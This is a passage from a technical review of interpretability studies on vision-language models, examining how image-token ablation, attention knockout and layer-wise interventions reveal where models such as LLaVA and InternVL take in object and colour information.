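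These percentages also seem to come from far fewer than 4,318 images. Apart from the random baseline, every description and yes/no figure for LLaVA-1.5 is a multiple of 1/39 (33.33% is 13 out of 39, and 71.79% is 28 out of 39). The open-question figures fit a sample of 90. If the sample of 39 is right, the 33% has an uncertainty range of about 20% to 50%, and the advantage of the 20 gradient tokens on the yes/no question amounts to two images. The difference between 72% and 2% is still too large for the small sample to explain. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, showed the same pattern, with yes/no figures that fit a sample of 488. Replacing the object's tokens made 28% of its answers wrong, and replacing the object's tokens and their neighbours made 86% wrong, compared with 27% for 40 gradient-chosen tokens and none for 40 random ones.

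The random baseline is weaker than it looks because its forty tokens are scattered across the image. Any one object loses about 7% of its tokens on average, whereas the object ablation removes a contiguous region. Ablating a region of the same shape elsewhere in the image would have been a fairer comparison, because it would show how much losing a contiguous region disturbs the model regardless of what was there.

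### What the filter selects for, and why neighbours matter

The second filter keeps only photos in which LLaVA needs the object's pixels to name it. LLaVA might infer a keyboard from a desk and a monitor. If it still names the keyboard when noise covers it, the filter removes the photo. The percentages therefore do not estimate how often LLaVA relies on object tokens in ordinary photographs, where context is often enough to identify the object. But the filter does not determine where the information goes after the pixels enter CLIP. It could have ended up in the register tokens or spread across the image, and the experiment shows that most of it stays near the object.

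Object information also sits in the tokens next to the object, probably because of how attention works in CLIP. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) maps attention in CLIP's second-to-last layer and shows that an ordinary patch receives attention mainly from the patches around it, so those neighbours take in some of its content. When a researcher replaces only the tokens on the object, the language model can still use the object information in the surrounding tokens.

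This is the problem of redundant copies that makes tests of necessity misleading. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, ran into it when they tried to score single image tokens in LLaVA-1.5. Removing one token while the others remained often changed the probability of the answer very little. They therefore scored each token by removing all the others and comparing the result with a run that had no image tokens left:

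$$I(k) = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{only token } k) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{no image tokens})$$

This is a test of sufficiency, so a token can score high even when the model does not need it, because neighbouring tokens hold the same information.

The neighbours may also matter because they show the object's surroundings, such as the grass around a cow, which may help the model interpret the little information about the cow that remains. Neo and colleagues always replaced the ring of neighbours together with the object, so their results do not separate leaked information from context. If replacing the ring alone did almost no harm, but replacing it with the object did a lot, the two would hold redundant copies of information about the object.

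### Register tokens

Replacing the register tokens had almost no effect on object identification. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in LLaVA-1.5-13B, where an average of 3.3 of the 576 patches had high norms. Their results on six kinds of question did not change when they left these patches out of the groups they blocked.

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) go further in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, arguing that these tokens are mostly placeholders. Across 1,000 images, the average high-norm vectors of any two images had a cosine similarity above 0.99. Deleting the high-norm tokens changed the average benchmark score of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 52.7 to 52.8. In their analysis, about 40% of all image tokens carry nothing specific to the image, which may help to explain why Neo and colleagues could replace 250 random tokens with so little effect.

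However, tokens with a similarity of 0.99 can still carry information about individual images. Suppose each vector consists of a large part shared by all images and a smaller, unrelated part specific to one image, which is $r$ times as long as the shared part. The cosine similarity between two images' vectors is then $1/(1+r^2)$, which is 0.99 for $r = 0.1$. The specific part can thus be a tenth as long as the shared part, which is very long in these tokens. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) reports that high-norm tokens in another image encoder, DINOv2, carry image-dependent information despite their apparent similarity.

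Luo and colleagues found the same in LLaVA. They prevented the image tokens from exchanging information inside the language model and decoded each one into words. For pictures of cats, the high-norm tokens often gave "cat", while ordinary tokens gave far fewer fitting words. With only the high-norm tokens as image input, the model still did well on questions about the general content of simple pictures, but it answered questions about details in complex pictures better without these tokens.

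These findings are compatible. A few high-norm tokens can be enough to answer a general question about a simple picture, and the model can still answer without them because the other tokens hold the same information. Neo and colleagues tested whether the high-norm tokens were necessary, and only for small objects, which are the least likely to be included in a summary of the whole image.

### Where information enters is not where a concept forms

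On the four claims about the colour brown, mean ablation at the input provides good evidence that the language model, by default, takes in information about an object at the image token positions where the object is.

Replacing the image tokens removes everything they held, including colour, texture and outline as well as the kind of object, so the effect doesn't show that the model represents an object in those tokens. Each token on a dog might hold only the fur and edges in its own patch, and later layers of the language model might use these to identify the dog. Replacing the tokens would then have the same effect, because it would remove the information those layers use.

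Another result makes this extreme version less likely. Fan and colleagues compressed objects until each fitted into a single patch, and found that one image token could carry the object's identity, colour and shape together. This shows what a token can hold, but not whether the model uses it as a concept. Ablation is poorly suited to testing that because it can only make the model fail. If the model does use the token as a concept, changing that concept should change the answer in a way the researcher can predict.

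### Object tokens and the extent of an object

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) made such a prediction for one property, the extent of an object. They studied both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5-8B, a newer model that cuts large images into tiles and adds a small version of the whole picture. In the localisation task, the models gave the coordinates of a box around an object. The area where this box overlapped the true box was divided by the total area the two covered. A box counted as correct if this ratio exceeded a threshold, and the score averages the results for thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. In the classification task, the models listed the objects in the image from a fixed set of categories.

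To exclude objects that the models could identify from context alone, the researchers removed each object from its image and filled the gap with plausible background. They kept only objects that all three models recognised in the original image and missed in the altered one. This left 2,248 objects in 1,720 COCO images. The objects covered from 0.4% to 60% of the image, a much wider range than in the earlier study.

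They first repeated the mean ablation. The table shows the scores as percentages. For LLaVA, the object's tokens made up an average of 8% of the image tokens.

| Condition | LLaVA-7B, box | LLaVA-7B, category | InternVL, box | InternVL, category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaced | 35.3 | 58.1 | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| Object tokens | 5.9 | 19.4 | 11.3 | 33.2 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 0.7 | 11.3 | 3.8 | 23.7 |
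| Highest gradient scores, 8% | 15.8 | 44.0 | 30.1 | 74.7 |
| Random, 8% | 35.1 | 56.6 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Register tokens | 35.1 | 59.5 | 72.6 | 83.4 |

Here, replacing the object's own tokens accounts for most of the drop in performance, and in LLaVA it has a clearly larger effect than replacing an equal number of tokens chosen by gradient. A second dataset, Pascal VOC, gave similar results. These results support localisation at the input much more strongly than the smaller samples did.

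The three models still recognised between 19% and 33% of the objects after all the objects' tokens were replaced. Information about the objects may have leaked into the surrounding tokens, which would fit the further drop when adjacent tokens were replaced too. But the models may also have guessed from context. They guessed even when the object had been removed from the picture and the background filled in, listing it in 27% to 45% of cases and wrongly answering "yes" in 56% to 70% when asked directly whether it was there. Context may have more influence when tokens are replaced with average vectors, because these, unlike filled-in background, give no evidence that the object is absent. The models' tendency to answer "yes" could also explain why the yes/no test of Neo and colleagues showed the smallest losses.

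Schaumlöffel and colleagues then enlarged objects by copying randomly chosen tokens from inside an object onto the positions just outside it, so that an eye might end up below a mouth. The predicted boxes grew too, best matching the true box enlarged by one ring when one ring of tokens was added, and by two rings when two were added. The researchers call this *containerization*, meaning that an object's tokens together mark its extent, largely regardless of their arrangement.

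They also tested the arrangement directly by shuffling the tokens inside the object's outline.

| Localisation score (%) | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 35.3 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| Shuffled within the object | 35.3 | 45.2 | 37.7 |
| Shuffled over the whole image | 1.9 | 0.3 | 4.7 |

The results support containerization for LLaVA-1.5 but only partly for InternVL, whose score falls by almost half. The paper describes this, like the other models' declines, as a slight drop compared with shuffling the whole image. InternVL may use finer cues, such as which tokens contain an edge of the object, and shuffling moves these edges inwards. LLaVA's boxes are less accurate to begin with, so it may have less precision to lose.

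Shuffling the tokens within the object did not hurt classification, and shuffling all the image tokens lowered InternVL's score by only about two points and slightly raised LLaVA's. The layout of the tokens hardly matters for listing what is in a picture. However, the tokens were shuffled after the image encoder, so CLIP had already processed every part of the dog in its proper place.

The enlargement experiment tests for concepts more directly than ablation does, because it changes the answer in a specific direction. But a model may pass it by simply finding all tokens that resemble "dog" and drawing a box around the outermost ones, without treating the dog as a single object. Copying some dog tokens to a far corner of the image could help distinguish this procedure from one that groups tokens into objects. The simpler procedure would stretch the box across the whole image, while a model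 that groups tokens should choose one dog or report two.

InternVL's two views of the image are also largely redundant for classification. Replacing the object's tokens only in the small overall picture lowered classification by 9.5 points, and replacing them only in the detailed tiles lowered it by 6.6, but replacing them in both lowered it by 50.1. Schaumlöffel and colleagues nevertheless describe the views as complementary, not redundant. The overall picture matters more for localisation, which fell by 36.4 points when the object's tokens were replaced there, compared with 9.7 for the tiles.

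### Removing image tokens partway through the model

All these replacements took place before the language model's first layer. Intervening at later layers shows which layers still use the image tokens. Wu and colleagues deleted all image tokens from a given layer onward and looked for the earliest layer at which this no longer reduced accuracy, which they call the information horizon.

| Model | General questions | Reading text in images |
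|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | about 15–16 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28 layers) | 20 | 27 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 20 | 34 |

The general questions came from ScienceQA, POPE and MME, a broad test of perception and knowledge. LLaVA-1.5 can answer these without the image from about halfway through its layers. This agrees with the trace by Li and colleagues, in which the effect of restoring activations shifted from the image tokens to the last position around layer 14. Reading text requires the image for more layers, and Qwen2.5-VL needs it almost to the end. Wu and colleagues attribute the newer models' longer use of the image to better vision, but the three models also differ in their encoders, training and number of image tokens.

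In the paper's experiments, deleting the image tokens stops affecting the answer at deeper layers. The paper describes the information in those tokens as vanishing with depth, but the same result can occur while the information is still there, if what the answer requires has already been copied to the text positions. Using the logit lens, Neo and colleagues found that object names are in fact easiest to decode from LLaVA's image tokens well after layer 16.

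A single token's score measures how much that token raises the probability of the correct answer. Deleting the 75% of tokens with the lowest scores at layer 10 improved LLaVA's result on MME by 27.8%. Wu and colleagues suggest that these tokens distract the model, but selecting them this way uses the correct answers, so some improvement would follow even if no token were distracting.

Deleting the image tokens too early lowers scores sharply on some benchmarks but only slightly on others. For comparison, Wu and colleagues tested a method that drops all image tokens at one fixed layer. When LLaVA kept all 576 tokens for about the first third of its layers, an average of 192 per layer, its POPE score fell from 85.9 to 51.3, while its ScienceQA score fell only from 69.5 to 67.6. When it kept them for between three and four layers, an average of 64 per layer, POPE fell to 25.2 and ScienceQA to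 65.2. Many ScienceQA questions evidently don't require the picture, so they are of little use for finding out when the model uses it.

### Replacing what a layer does with the image

Deleting image tokens can only show the point after which the model no longer needs the image. In *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) also looked for the point where the model starts to need it. They kept the image tokens in the sequence but, at those positions, replaced the output of each of seven matrices in every layer with its average over 100 examples. These matrices produce the inputs and outputs of attention and of the feed-forward network.

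If this happens in every layer up to layer $\ell$, an image token becomes

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{0} + \sum_{k \le \ell} \left( \bar a^{k} + \bar f^{k} \right)$$

where $\bar a^k$ and $\bar f^k$ are the average attention and feed-forward outputs of layer $k$. The token keeps its original content, $h_i^0$, and gains only constants. The text positions learn almost nothing about the picture in these layers, because what they receive from the image positions is an average too. If accuracy survives, the model needs neither to process the image tokens nor to read them in those layers. It may still need the tokens themselves, since later layers can read the content that passed through unchanged.

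The researchers replaced image tokens across progressively more layers, working forward from the first layer and backward from the last, in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.6. Accuracy often held up when they replaced the tokens in many early or many late layers, but dropped once the replacement reached the middle layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the sensitive layers were roughly 14 to 21. Replacing text tokens in the same way reduced accuracy at almost every layer.

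Fan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They found that skipping the processing of image tokens inside the language model made little difference on most standard tasks. For the tasks that did benefit from this processing, feeding the tokens directly into a middle layer was enough. Together these results cast further doubt on the early peaks that Basu and colleagues found in LLaVA. If image tokens are often unnecessary before the middle layers, the effects in layers 1 to 4 more likely concern the words of the question.

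How much replacement a model tolerates depends on the task. Chowdhury and colleagues chose the layers for each benchmark so that accuracy on 100 validation questions fell by at most 3% of its original value, then ran the full test. The figures are for the 7B version of LLaVA-1.6.

| Benchmark | Original accuracy | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| AI2D (scientific diagrams) | 0.642 | 0.641 |
| POPE (object presence) | 0.848 | 0.831 |
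| ScienceQA | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| TextVQA (text in photos) | 0.601 | 0.524 |
| CV-Bench (counting, depth and similar tasks) | 0.598 | 0.506 |

On CV-Bench the loss is 15% rather than 3%. With 100 questions and an accuracy near 0.6, a 3% tolerance is about two answers, so the choice of layers depends heavily on chance. This makes the boundaries of the sensitive band uncertain, although its edge can be abrupt. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, raising the tolerance from 3% to 5% reduced the computation on POPE only from 1.13 to 0.97 trillion operations, but accuracy fell from 0.858 to 0.526, close to chance for a yes/no test.

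Chowdhury and colleagues also compared the mean with other replacements. Zeros and random noise did more immediate damage in the early layers, especially on ScienceQA, and activations taken from a random image token gave unstable results. This also supports using the mean in the object ablations.

Further training can recover some of the lost accuracy. The researchers added small weight matrices to the layers with replacements, applied them only at the text positions, and trained them on 100 examples. Accuracy on CV-Bench rose from 0.506 to 0.628, above that of the original model. Some of this gain may come from practice with the benchmark's questions, which the original model did not have, so it is unclear how much the model learned to compensate for the missing image processing.

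## Blocking attention between image, question and answer

Attention knockout blocks individual attention links while keeping the image token in place. For example, the question tokens can still attend to that token while the last position cannot. This lets researchers compare the direct route with the one through the text, whereas replacing the token cuts off both. Two groups used attention knockout on LLaVA-1.5 and reached conflicting conclusions. One concluded that the last position gets information about objects directly from the image tokens. The other found that it gets almost nothing from them and relies on the question tokens.

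### How attention knockout works

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced attention knockout to study how text-only models recall facts. In each layer, position $i$ assigns a score $s_{ij}$ to every position $j$, and the softmax function turns these scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij} + m_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik} + m_{ik}}}$$

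The mask entry $m_{ij}$ is 0 if position $i$ may attend to position $j$, and minus infinity if it may not. Language models already use minus infinity to hide later positions. Knockout sets more entries to minus infinity in all attention heads of the chosen layers. The blocked positions then get a weight of 0, and the remaining weights increase so that they still sum to 1.

Suppose the last position gives a weight of 0.5 to an image token on the cow's flank, 0.3 to the question token "animal" and 0.2 to itself. If a researcher blocks the image token, the other two weights double, to 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

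This matters if "animal" also holds information about the colour. Suppose the signal for "brown" has strength 1 at the flank, 0.5 at "animal" and 0 at the last position. In the intact model, attention brings in 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. After the knockout, it brings in 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The flank had contributed 0.5, but the signal falls by only 0.35 because the weight on "animal" rises from 0.3 to 0.6, which makes up for part of the loss.

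Knockout can therefore underestimate a link. It can also overestimate one, because blocking some positions increases the attention weights on the others. If the blocked positions had 95% of the weight, the other weights grow twentyfold, and the resulting mixture may be unlike any seen in training. The answer could then get worse even if the blocked positions held nothing useful.

Researchers usually block a link in several neighbouring layers at once, because information blocked in one layer might pass in the next. It may also have passed before the first blocked layer. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this leakage as a limitation and say they were looking for links that remain critical despite it. A large effect is therefore more informative than a small one, which may only mean that the information passed through the same link in other layers or through a different link.

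### From the object's tokens to the last position

Neo and colleagues applied knockout to the 100 open questions from their replacement experiment, such as "What is on the bed?", and again began the model's reply with "It is a". They blocked attention from the last position to chosen image tokens, either in about ten neighbouring layers or in all layers. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed correct.

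| Hidden from the last position | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 100 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 93 | 82 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 100 | 99 | 90 | 82 | 89 | 67 |
| Object and two rings | 100 | 100 | 91 | 80 | 91 | 68 |
| All image tokens except the object and adjacent ones | 88 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 98 | 82 |

Blocking the link from the object's region has the largest effect in layers 15 to 24, where 82% of the answers remain correct. Neo and colleagues conclude that the model extracts information about the object directly from the object's image tokens in the middle to late layers. The knockout hides only a small region and leaves the rest of the model intact, so the lost answers are reasonable evidence that the last position normally reads some of the information in that region. LLaVA-Phi-3, a related model, showed the same pattern with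 a sliding window of ten layers.

However, 67% of the answers remain correct when the last position cannot attend to the object's region in any layer, so these answers do not need the direct link. Most of them do need the information in the object's tokens, since replacing those tokens had left only 13% of the answers correct.

The information behind these answers must have travelled through other positions. It may have passed through the question tokens or through the words "It" and "is" at the start of the reply, which also come after the image. It could also have passed through other image tokens, though probably not those in the bottom row, because blocking the rest of the image from that row changed no answers. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities. It also never hides the whole image from the last position at once, so the surviving answers might partly depend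 on object information that had leaked beyond the adjacent tokens.

In the last row of the table, hiding everything except the object's region in layers 1 to 10 leaves 88% of the answers correct, whereas doing the same in layers 5 to 14 has no effect. Neo and colleagues suggest that the model takes in the context of the scene in its early layers. But this knockout hides most of the image tokens, which may change the attention weights on the remaining positions enough to cause the mistakes on its own.

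### Two transfers from the image to the question

Zhang and colleagues used questions from GQA, a dataset of photographs with annotated objects. They selected six question types that LLaVA-1.5-13B answers well, averaging 920 examples each, and kept only the questions that the model under study answered correctly.

| Type | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChooseAttr | What was used to make the door, wood or metal? | Wood |
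| ChooseCat | Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door? | Bed |
| ChooseRel | Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed? | Right |
| CompareAttr | What is common to the bike and the dog? | Color |
| LogicalObj | Are there either women or men that are running? | No |
| QueryAttr | In which part of the image is the dog? | Left |

The effect of blocking attention is measured as the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer. If the probability of "Wood" falls from 0.9 to 0.36, the change is −60%, whether or not another word becomes more likely. Each measurement blocks attention in nine layers centered on the reported layer, so the value for layer 10 comes from blocking attention in layers 6 to 14.

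When the question tokens could not attend to the image, the probability fell at two depths. It fell by about 60% on average around layers 0 to 4. Around layer 10, it fell by about 21% on average for the three Choose types and QueryAttr, and by less for the other two. Preventing the last position from attending to the question tokens reduced the probability in the middle layers for all six types, by up to about 30% for ChooseAttr. Blocking the last position's attention to the image made little difference, except for a slight drop with QueryAttr.

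Zhang and colleagues then divided the image tokens into those covering the objects mentioned in the question and all the others. Blocking the other tokens accounted for most of the drop in the early layers, while blocking the object tokens accounted for most of the drop around layer 10. They infer that the question tokens first receive general information from the whole image, then information about the relevant objects, and that the last position gets the combined result from the question tokens.

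The second stage has good support. The objects' tokens are usually the smaller group, yet blocking them around layer 10 has the larger effect, so the number of blocked tokens cannot explain the result. The two drops also appeared with other window sizes, from 1 to 15 layers, although they merged as the window grew. Results were similar for three other LLaVA models and for questions that require outside knowledge, including some from OK-VQA, the dataset that Basu and colleagues drew on.

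The first stage is less certain. Blocking the larger group removes more attention weight, which may disrupt the model in addition to removing information. When Chowdhury and colleagues let the question tokens attend only to averages in many early layers, LLaVA-1.6 often kept its accuracy. Part of the 60% drop may therefore come from the missing attention weight rather than missing information about the picture. The two results could also be compatible, since accuracy can survive a large drop in probability. The first drop was much smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B than in the 13B version, which suggests that the importance of this stage varies even within one family of models.

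A researcher could test this by letting the question tokens attend to a different image in the early layers, instead of blocking their attention to the image. This would keep the attention weights close to normal. If the answer got as much worse as it does with blocking, the early layers would be transferring information about the particular image.

Blocking the link from the question to the last position is ambiguous in a different way, because it hides both the question itself and any visual information the question tokens have collected. Without access to the words "wood or metal", the model would have trouble answering even if it had perfect access to the door. The evidence for the text-mediated route therefore comes from combining this result with the effect of blocking the question tokens' attention to the image. If the question tokens only specified what to look for, hiding the image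 from them should do little harm.

The timing also fits the text-mediated route. Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last position and found that the probability of the lower-case answer, such as "wood", rose from near 0 to between 20% and 70% in the middle layers. This happened just after the second transfer into the question tokens, while the last position was still receiving information from them. In later layers "Wood" replaced "wood", so the model arrives at the right word before it capitalizes it. This shows only what is present at the last position, but it agrees with a further test in which the researchers removed all image tokens from the final 20 layers of LLaVA-1.6-13B. Accuracy did not change, and the model ran about 40% faster.

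These results are evidence that information travels through the blocked links and, if the disruption is small, that the model uses it by default. They do not show whether the question tokens receive a particular concept such as colour, because knockout, like token ablation, removes everything a link carries.

### Why the two studies disagree

Neo and colleagues found that hiding an object's region from the last position makes some answers wrong. Zhang and colleagues hid the whole image from the last position and found almost no effect for five of six question types, but the studies differ in several ways.

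| | Neo and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100, asking for the name of an object | About 920 of each of six types |
| Hidden from the last position | The object's region, or the rest of the image | The whole image |
| Layers blocked together | About ten, or all | Nine |
| Measure | Percentage of answers that stay correct | Relative change in the answer's probability |

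The measure probably does not explain the conflict. A probability can fall considerably before the answer changes, so the second study used the more sensitive measure. It also blocked more of the image, so it should have found the larger effect. Model size does not explain the conflict either, because Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in the 7B version.

The number of blocked layers may explain part of the difference. With attention blocked in nine layers of a 40-layer model, the last position can still attend to the image in the other 31. Neo and colleagues measured the 67% by blocking all layers, which the other study did not do. But they also blocked a window of ten layers, almost the same size as the other study's nine, and that still made 18% of the answers wrong.

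That leaves the task as a possible explanation. In the three Choose types, the question already contains the right answer, so the question tokens for "wood" and "metal" need only pick up enough from the door to favour one of them. In "What is on the bed?", the object's name appears nowhere in the prompt. QueryAttr, the one type with a slight direct effect, also gives no options, but neither does CompareAttr, which showed no such effect, so the presence of options cannot be the whole explanation. Another possibility is that one of the two routes is only a fallback for the other. Swaps between matched images can test this more directly.

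Running all the knockouts on the same questions would help. A researcher could hide the whole image in every layer, first from the last position, then from all other text positions, then from both, and record accuracy as well as probability. If either route can replace the other, each of the first two knockouts should lower both measures only slightly, and the third should lower them sharply.

### Captions, text in photos and reasoning

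Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *FG-TRACER* that the task matters. They also blocked nine layers at a time in LLaVA-1.5-13B and measured relative changes in probability, but chose tasks with different kinds of answers. The tasks were reading text in photographs (TextVQA), captioning COCO images, and answering questions about charts with step-by-step reasoning (ChartQA). In the first two, hiding the image from the last position clearly reduced the probability of the answer, mostly after visual information had reached the question tokens. Since Zhang and colleagues used the same model and window in their main experiments, the tasks are the likely reason for the difference.

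Answers of several words need a different measure, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Saporita and colleagues give the example of a 125-token answer, the average length in ChartQA. If every token becomes 5% less likely, the probability of the whole answer falls by 99.8%. They therefore take the $L$-th root of the product for an answer of $L$ tokens:

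$$\Delta = 100 \cdot \frac{\hat p^{1/L} - p^{1/L}}{p^{1/L}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the answer in the intact model and $\hat p$ its probability after the knockout. In the example, $\Delta$ is −5%.

The root makes long and short answers comparable, but it also shrinks the measured effect of a loss that affects a single word as the answer gets longer. If "brown" becomes ten times less likely in the caption "A brown cow stands in a field of green grass", with one token per word and nothing else changed, $\Delta$ is −21%. In a 125-token answer, the same loss gives −1.8%. A knockout that removes only the colour could therefore go almost unnoticed in a long description.

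Saporita and colleagues also measured the effect on single words in LLaVA's captions. Hiding the image from the text tokens reduced the probability of "that" by 82%, "another" by 70% and "near" by 55%, but that of "food" by only 1%. They conclude that words for relations and context depend strongly on the image, whereas "food" follows from phrases such as "a plate of". These figures show how much the next word depends on the image once the earlier words are known, not whether the model represents the thing the word names. The probability of "food" hardly changes even though the word refers to something visible. The largest drop is for "that", which refers to nothing visible, perhaps because many other words could have continued the sentence at that point.

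Neither of the two newer models in the study showed LLaVA's two-stage transfer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, visual information moved to the text tokens in a single stage in the middle layers. Llama 3.2-Vision, which like BLIP keeps the image outside the text sequence and uses cross-attention, also had a single stage, beginning at its first cross-attention layers. In captioning, both models continued to use the direct route throughout the later layers, while in LLaVA the effect of this route decreased towards the end.

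For the charts, the researchers also gave the models a finished chain of reasoning and measured only the final answer. Hiding the image from the text tokens then had a minimal effect on Qwen and Llama and a small effect on LLaVA. The reasoning already contained most of what the models needed from the chart.

### A summary of the image in the words of the prompt

In captioning, the prompt does not indicate which visual details will matter. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, studied what information the prompt's tokens hold in this case. They gave 80 COCO photographs to InternVL2-76B with the instruction "describe the image". Another language model then compared the objects in the normal description with those in the description produced after a knockout. An F1 score measures the overlap, and is 1 when the two lists match and 0 when they share no objects. Because the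 comparing model does not identify objects consistently, the practical maximum is about 0.8.

With the image hidden from all generated words, the score was 0.4. The model could then see the picture only through the tokens of the prompt, yet for a photo of a black cat in a bathroom sink it still described a black cat in a white sink. It missed the tap, the mouthwash and the toothpaste. The instruction was the same for every photo, so these tokens must have taken the cat and the sink from the image. (Some agreement would also arise by chance, since many COCO photographs contain people. Comparing descriptions of unrelated photos would show how much.)

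When the image was hidden from the prompt's tokens instead, the score was 0. Kaduri and colleagues take this as confirmation that these tokens hold an essential compressed representation of the image. But the outputs suggest another explanation. The model apologised, sometimes repeatedly, or said that it could not describe images. The generated words could still attend to every image token, so the visual information remained available. The prompt's tokens may need to encode that an image is present before the model starts to describe it, and a refusal scores 0 regardless of how much visual information was available to the model.

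A second experiment gives a better idea of what the tokens hold. After the model had processed a photo with the instruction to describe it, the researchers asked new yes/no questions from the MME benchmark. They restricted attention from these questions to the tokens of the original prompt, the few image tokens with the most attention, or both. The table shows accuracy in percent; guessing would give 50.

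| What the new question can attend to | Object present | Counting | Colour | Scene | Celebrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 98.3 | 81.7 | 86.7 | 83.5 | 83.2 |
| Prompt tokens only | 56.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 73.5 | 70.0 |
| 2% of image tokens only | 65.0 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 52.1 |
| Prompt tokens and 2% of image tokens | 85.0 | 78.3 | 70.0 | 80.3 | 77.9 |
| Prompt tokens and 5% of image tokens | 91.7 | 85.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 79.4 |

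The tokens of the prompt "Describe the image" alone help the model recognise a scene or a famous person, but they are no better than guessing for colours. This is consistent with the text-mediated route for the brown cow, because the tokens of "What colour is the animal?" could select the animal's colour, while "Describe the image" doesn't ask about any particular animal.

The middle layers again matter most in InternVL2-76B. Its descriptions scored between 0.75 and 0.81, close to the maximum, when it had access to the image only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the total. This held even when neither the prompt's tokens nor the generated words could attend to the image in any other layer. InternVL2-76B therefore doesn't need the early transfer that seemed important in LLaVA-1.5-13B, at least for naming the objects in a photo.

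Hiding the image from the generated words in all layers reduced the score to 0.4, but the score stayed near the maximum when the words could still attend to the image in the middle layers. The generated words therefore take details directly from the image in those layers. Kaduri and colleagues also examined objects that disappeared from the descriptions when this direct access was blocked. In the intact model's middle layers, attention from the words for these objects peaked on the object, or within one token of it, in almost 73% of cases. The generated words thus seem to draw on specific places in the image, although this finding comes from attention weights and not from an intervention on them.

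### Cutting access partway through an answer

Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, studied when a model no longer needs the image. Starting at a chosen layer or a chosen word of the answer, they blocked attention to the image but kept everything the model had already computed. They measured the loss in accuracy in percentage points. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 layers.

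When the model gave only the final answer to a counting question, it did not need the direct route, as hiding the image from the positions after the question caused no observed loss in accuracy, even when the researchers blocked every layer. Hiding the image from the question tokens reduced accuracy if the block began before about layer 44 for drawings of coloured shapes, or layer 24 for photographs. These results agree with the text-mediated route that Zhang and colleagues describe. They also fill a gap in that earlier evidence, because with every layer blocked, the last position could not have read the image directly.

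The result changed when the model had to reason step by step before answering. Cutting access to the image at the start of the reply caused a loss of 24 to 28 points in one set of drawings. Cutting it after 32 tokens of reasoning caused a loss about two thirds as large as cutting it after the first token, and cutting it after 64 caused only a small loss. The loss disappeared when the researchers kept the instruction to reason but made the model answer immediately, so the instruction was not the cause. The longer reply seems to create a need for the image, possibly because the model describes objects one by one and looks up each of them in the image.

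If so, the model should no longer need the image once the relevant details are in the text. Osaka and colleagues tested this with a drawing divided into quadrants. The first question asked which quadrant contained a particular object, such as the only red triangle, and the second asked how many blue objects were in the same quadrant. Cutting off access to the image just before the model mentioned the first colour of another object in that quadrant lowered the score by 16.7 points. Cutting it off once the model's text contained the necessary colours caused no loss. Writing down the colours may not explain this difference, because by then the model had also generated more text and might already have determined its answer. But supplying the colours in the prompt also removed the loss, while a description of similar length without them did not.

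The researchers also examined colour questions about photographs from GQA, such as "What color is the rope that the skier is holding?" Blocking the reply's attention to the image reduced accuracy only slightly as long as the question tokens could attend to the image. When they could not, the same block did reduce accuracy. So either route could supply the colour, and blocking one made the other matter more. Osaka and colleagues therefore warn that finding no drop in accuracy does not show that the image information is absent or unused.

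Visual information in the question tokens also has an effect that the wording of the reply does not explain. To show this, the researchers gave the model the same first 64 tokens of a reply each time and changed only whether the question tokens could attend to the image. They then blocked the rest of the reply from attending to the image.

| Question's access when the model wrote the 64 tokens | Question's access in the new run | Accuracy without the cut (%) | Accuracy with the cut (%) |
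|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Allowed | 87 | 81 |
| Allowed | Blocked | 80 | 66 |
| Blocked | Allowed | 83 | 67 |
| Blocked | Blocked | 69 | 33 |

With identical text, cutting off access to the image did more damage when the question tokens had never had that access. The differences were 8 points (uncertainty range 1 to 15) and 20 points (9 to 31). The activations at the question tokens, or those computed from them, apparently held visual information that the model could still use after the cut. The researchers did not establish this result for a second model, InternVL3-14B. When this model wrote freely, access during the question made a difference only if the cut came at the very start of the reply.

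## Swapping activations between matched images

Knocking out parts of the model or adding noise to its input can make it use a route that it does not use when intact. Interchange patching avoids this damage by using two intact photos and copying activations from the run on one into the run on the other. Suppose the model is asked what colour the cow is in two photos, one of a brown cow and one of a black cow. If copying the question tokens' activations from the black cow's run into the brown cow's run changes the answer from "brown" to "black", the model took the colour from those tokens.

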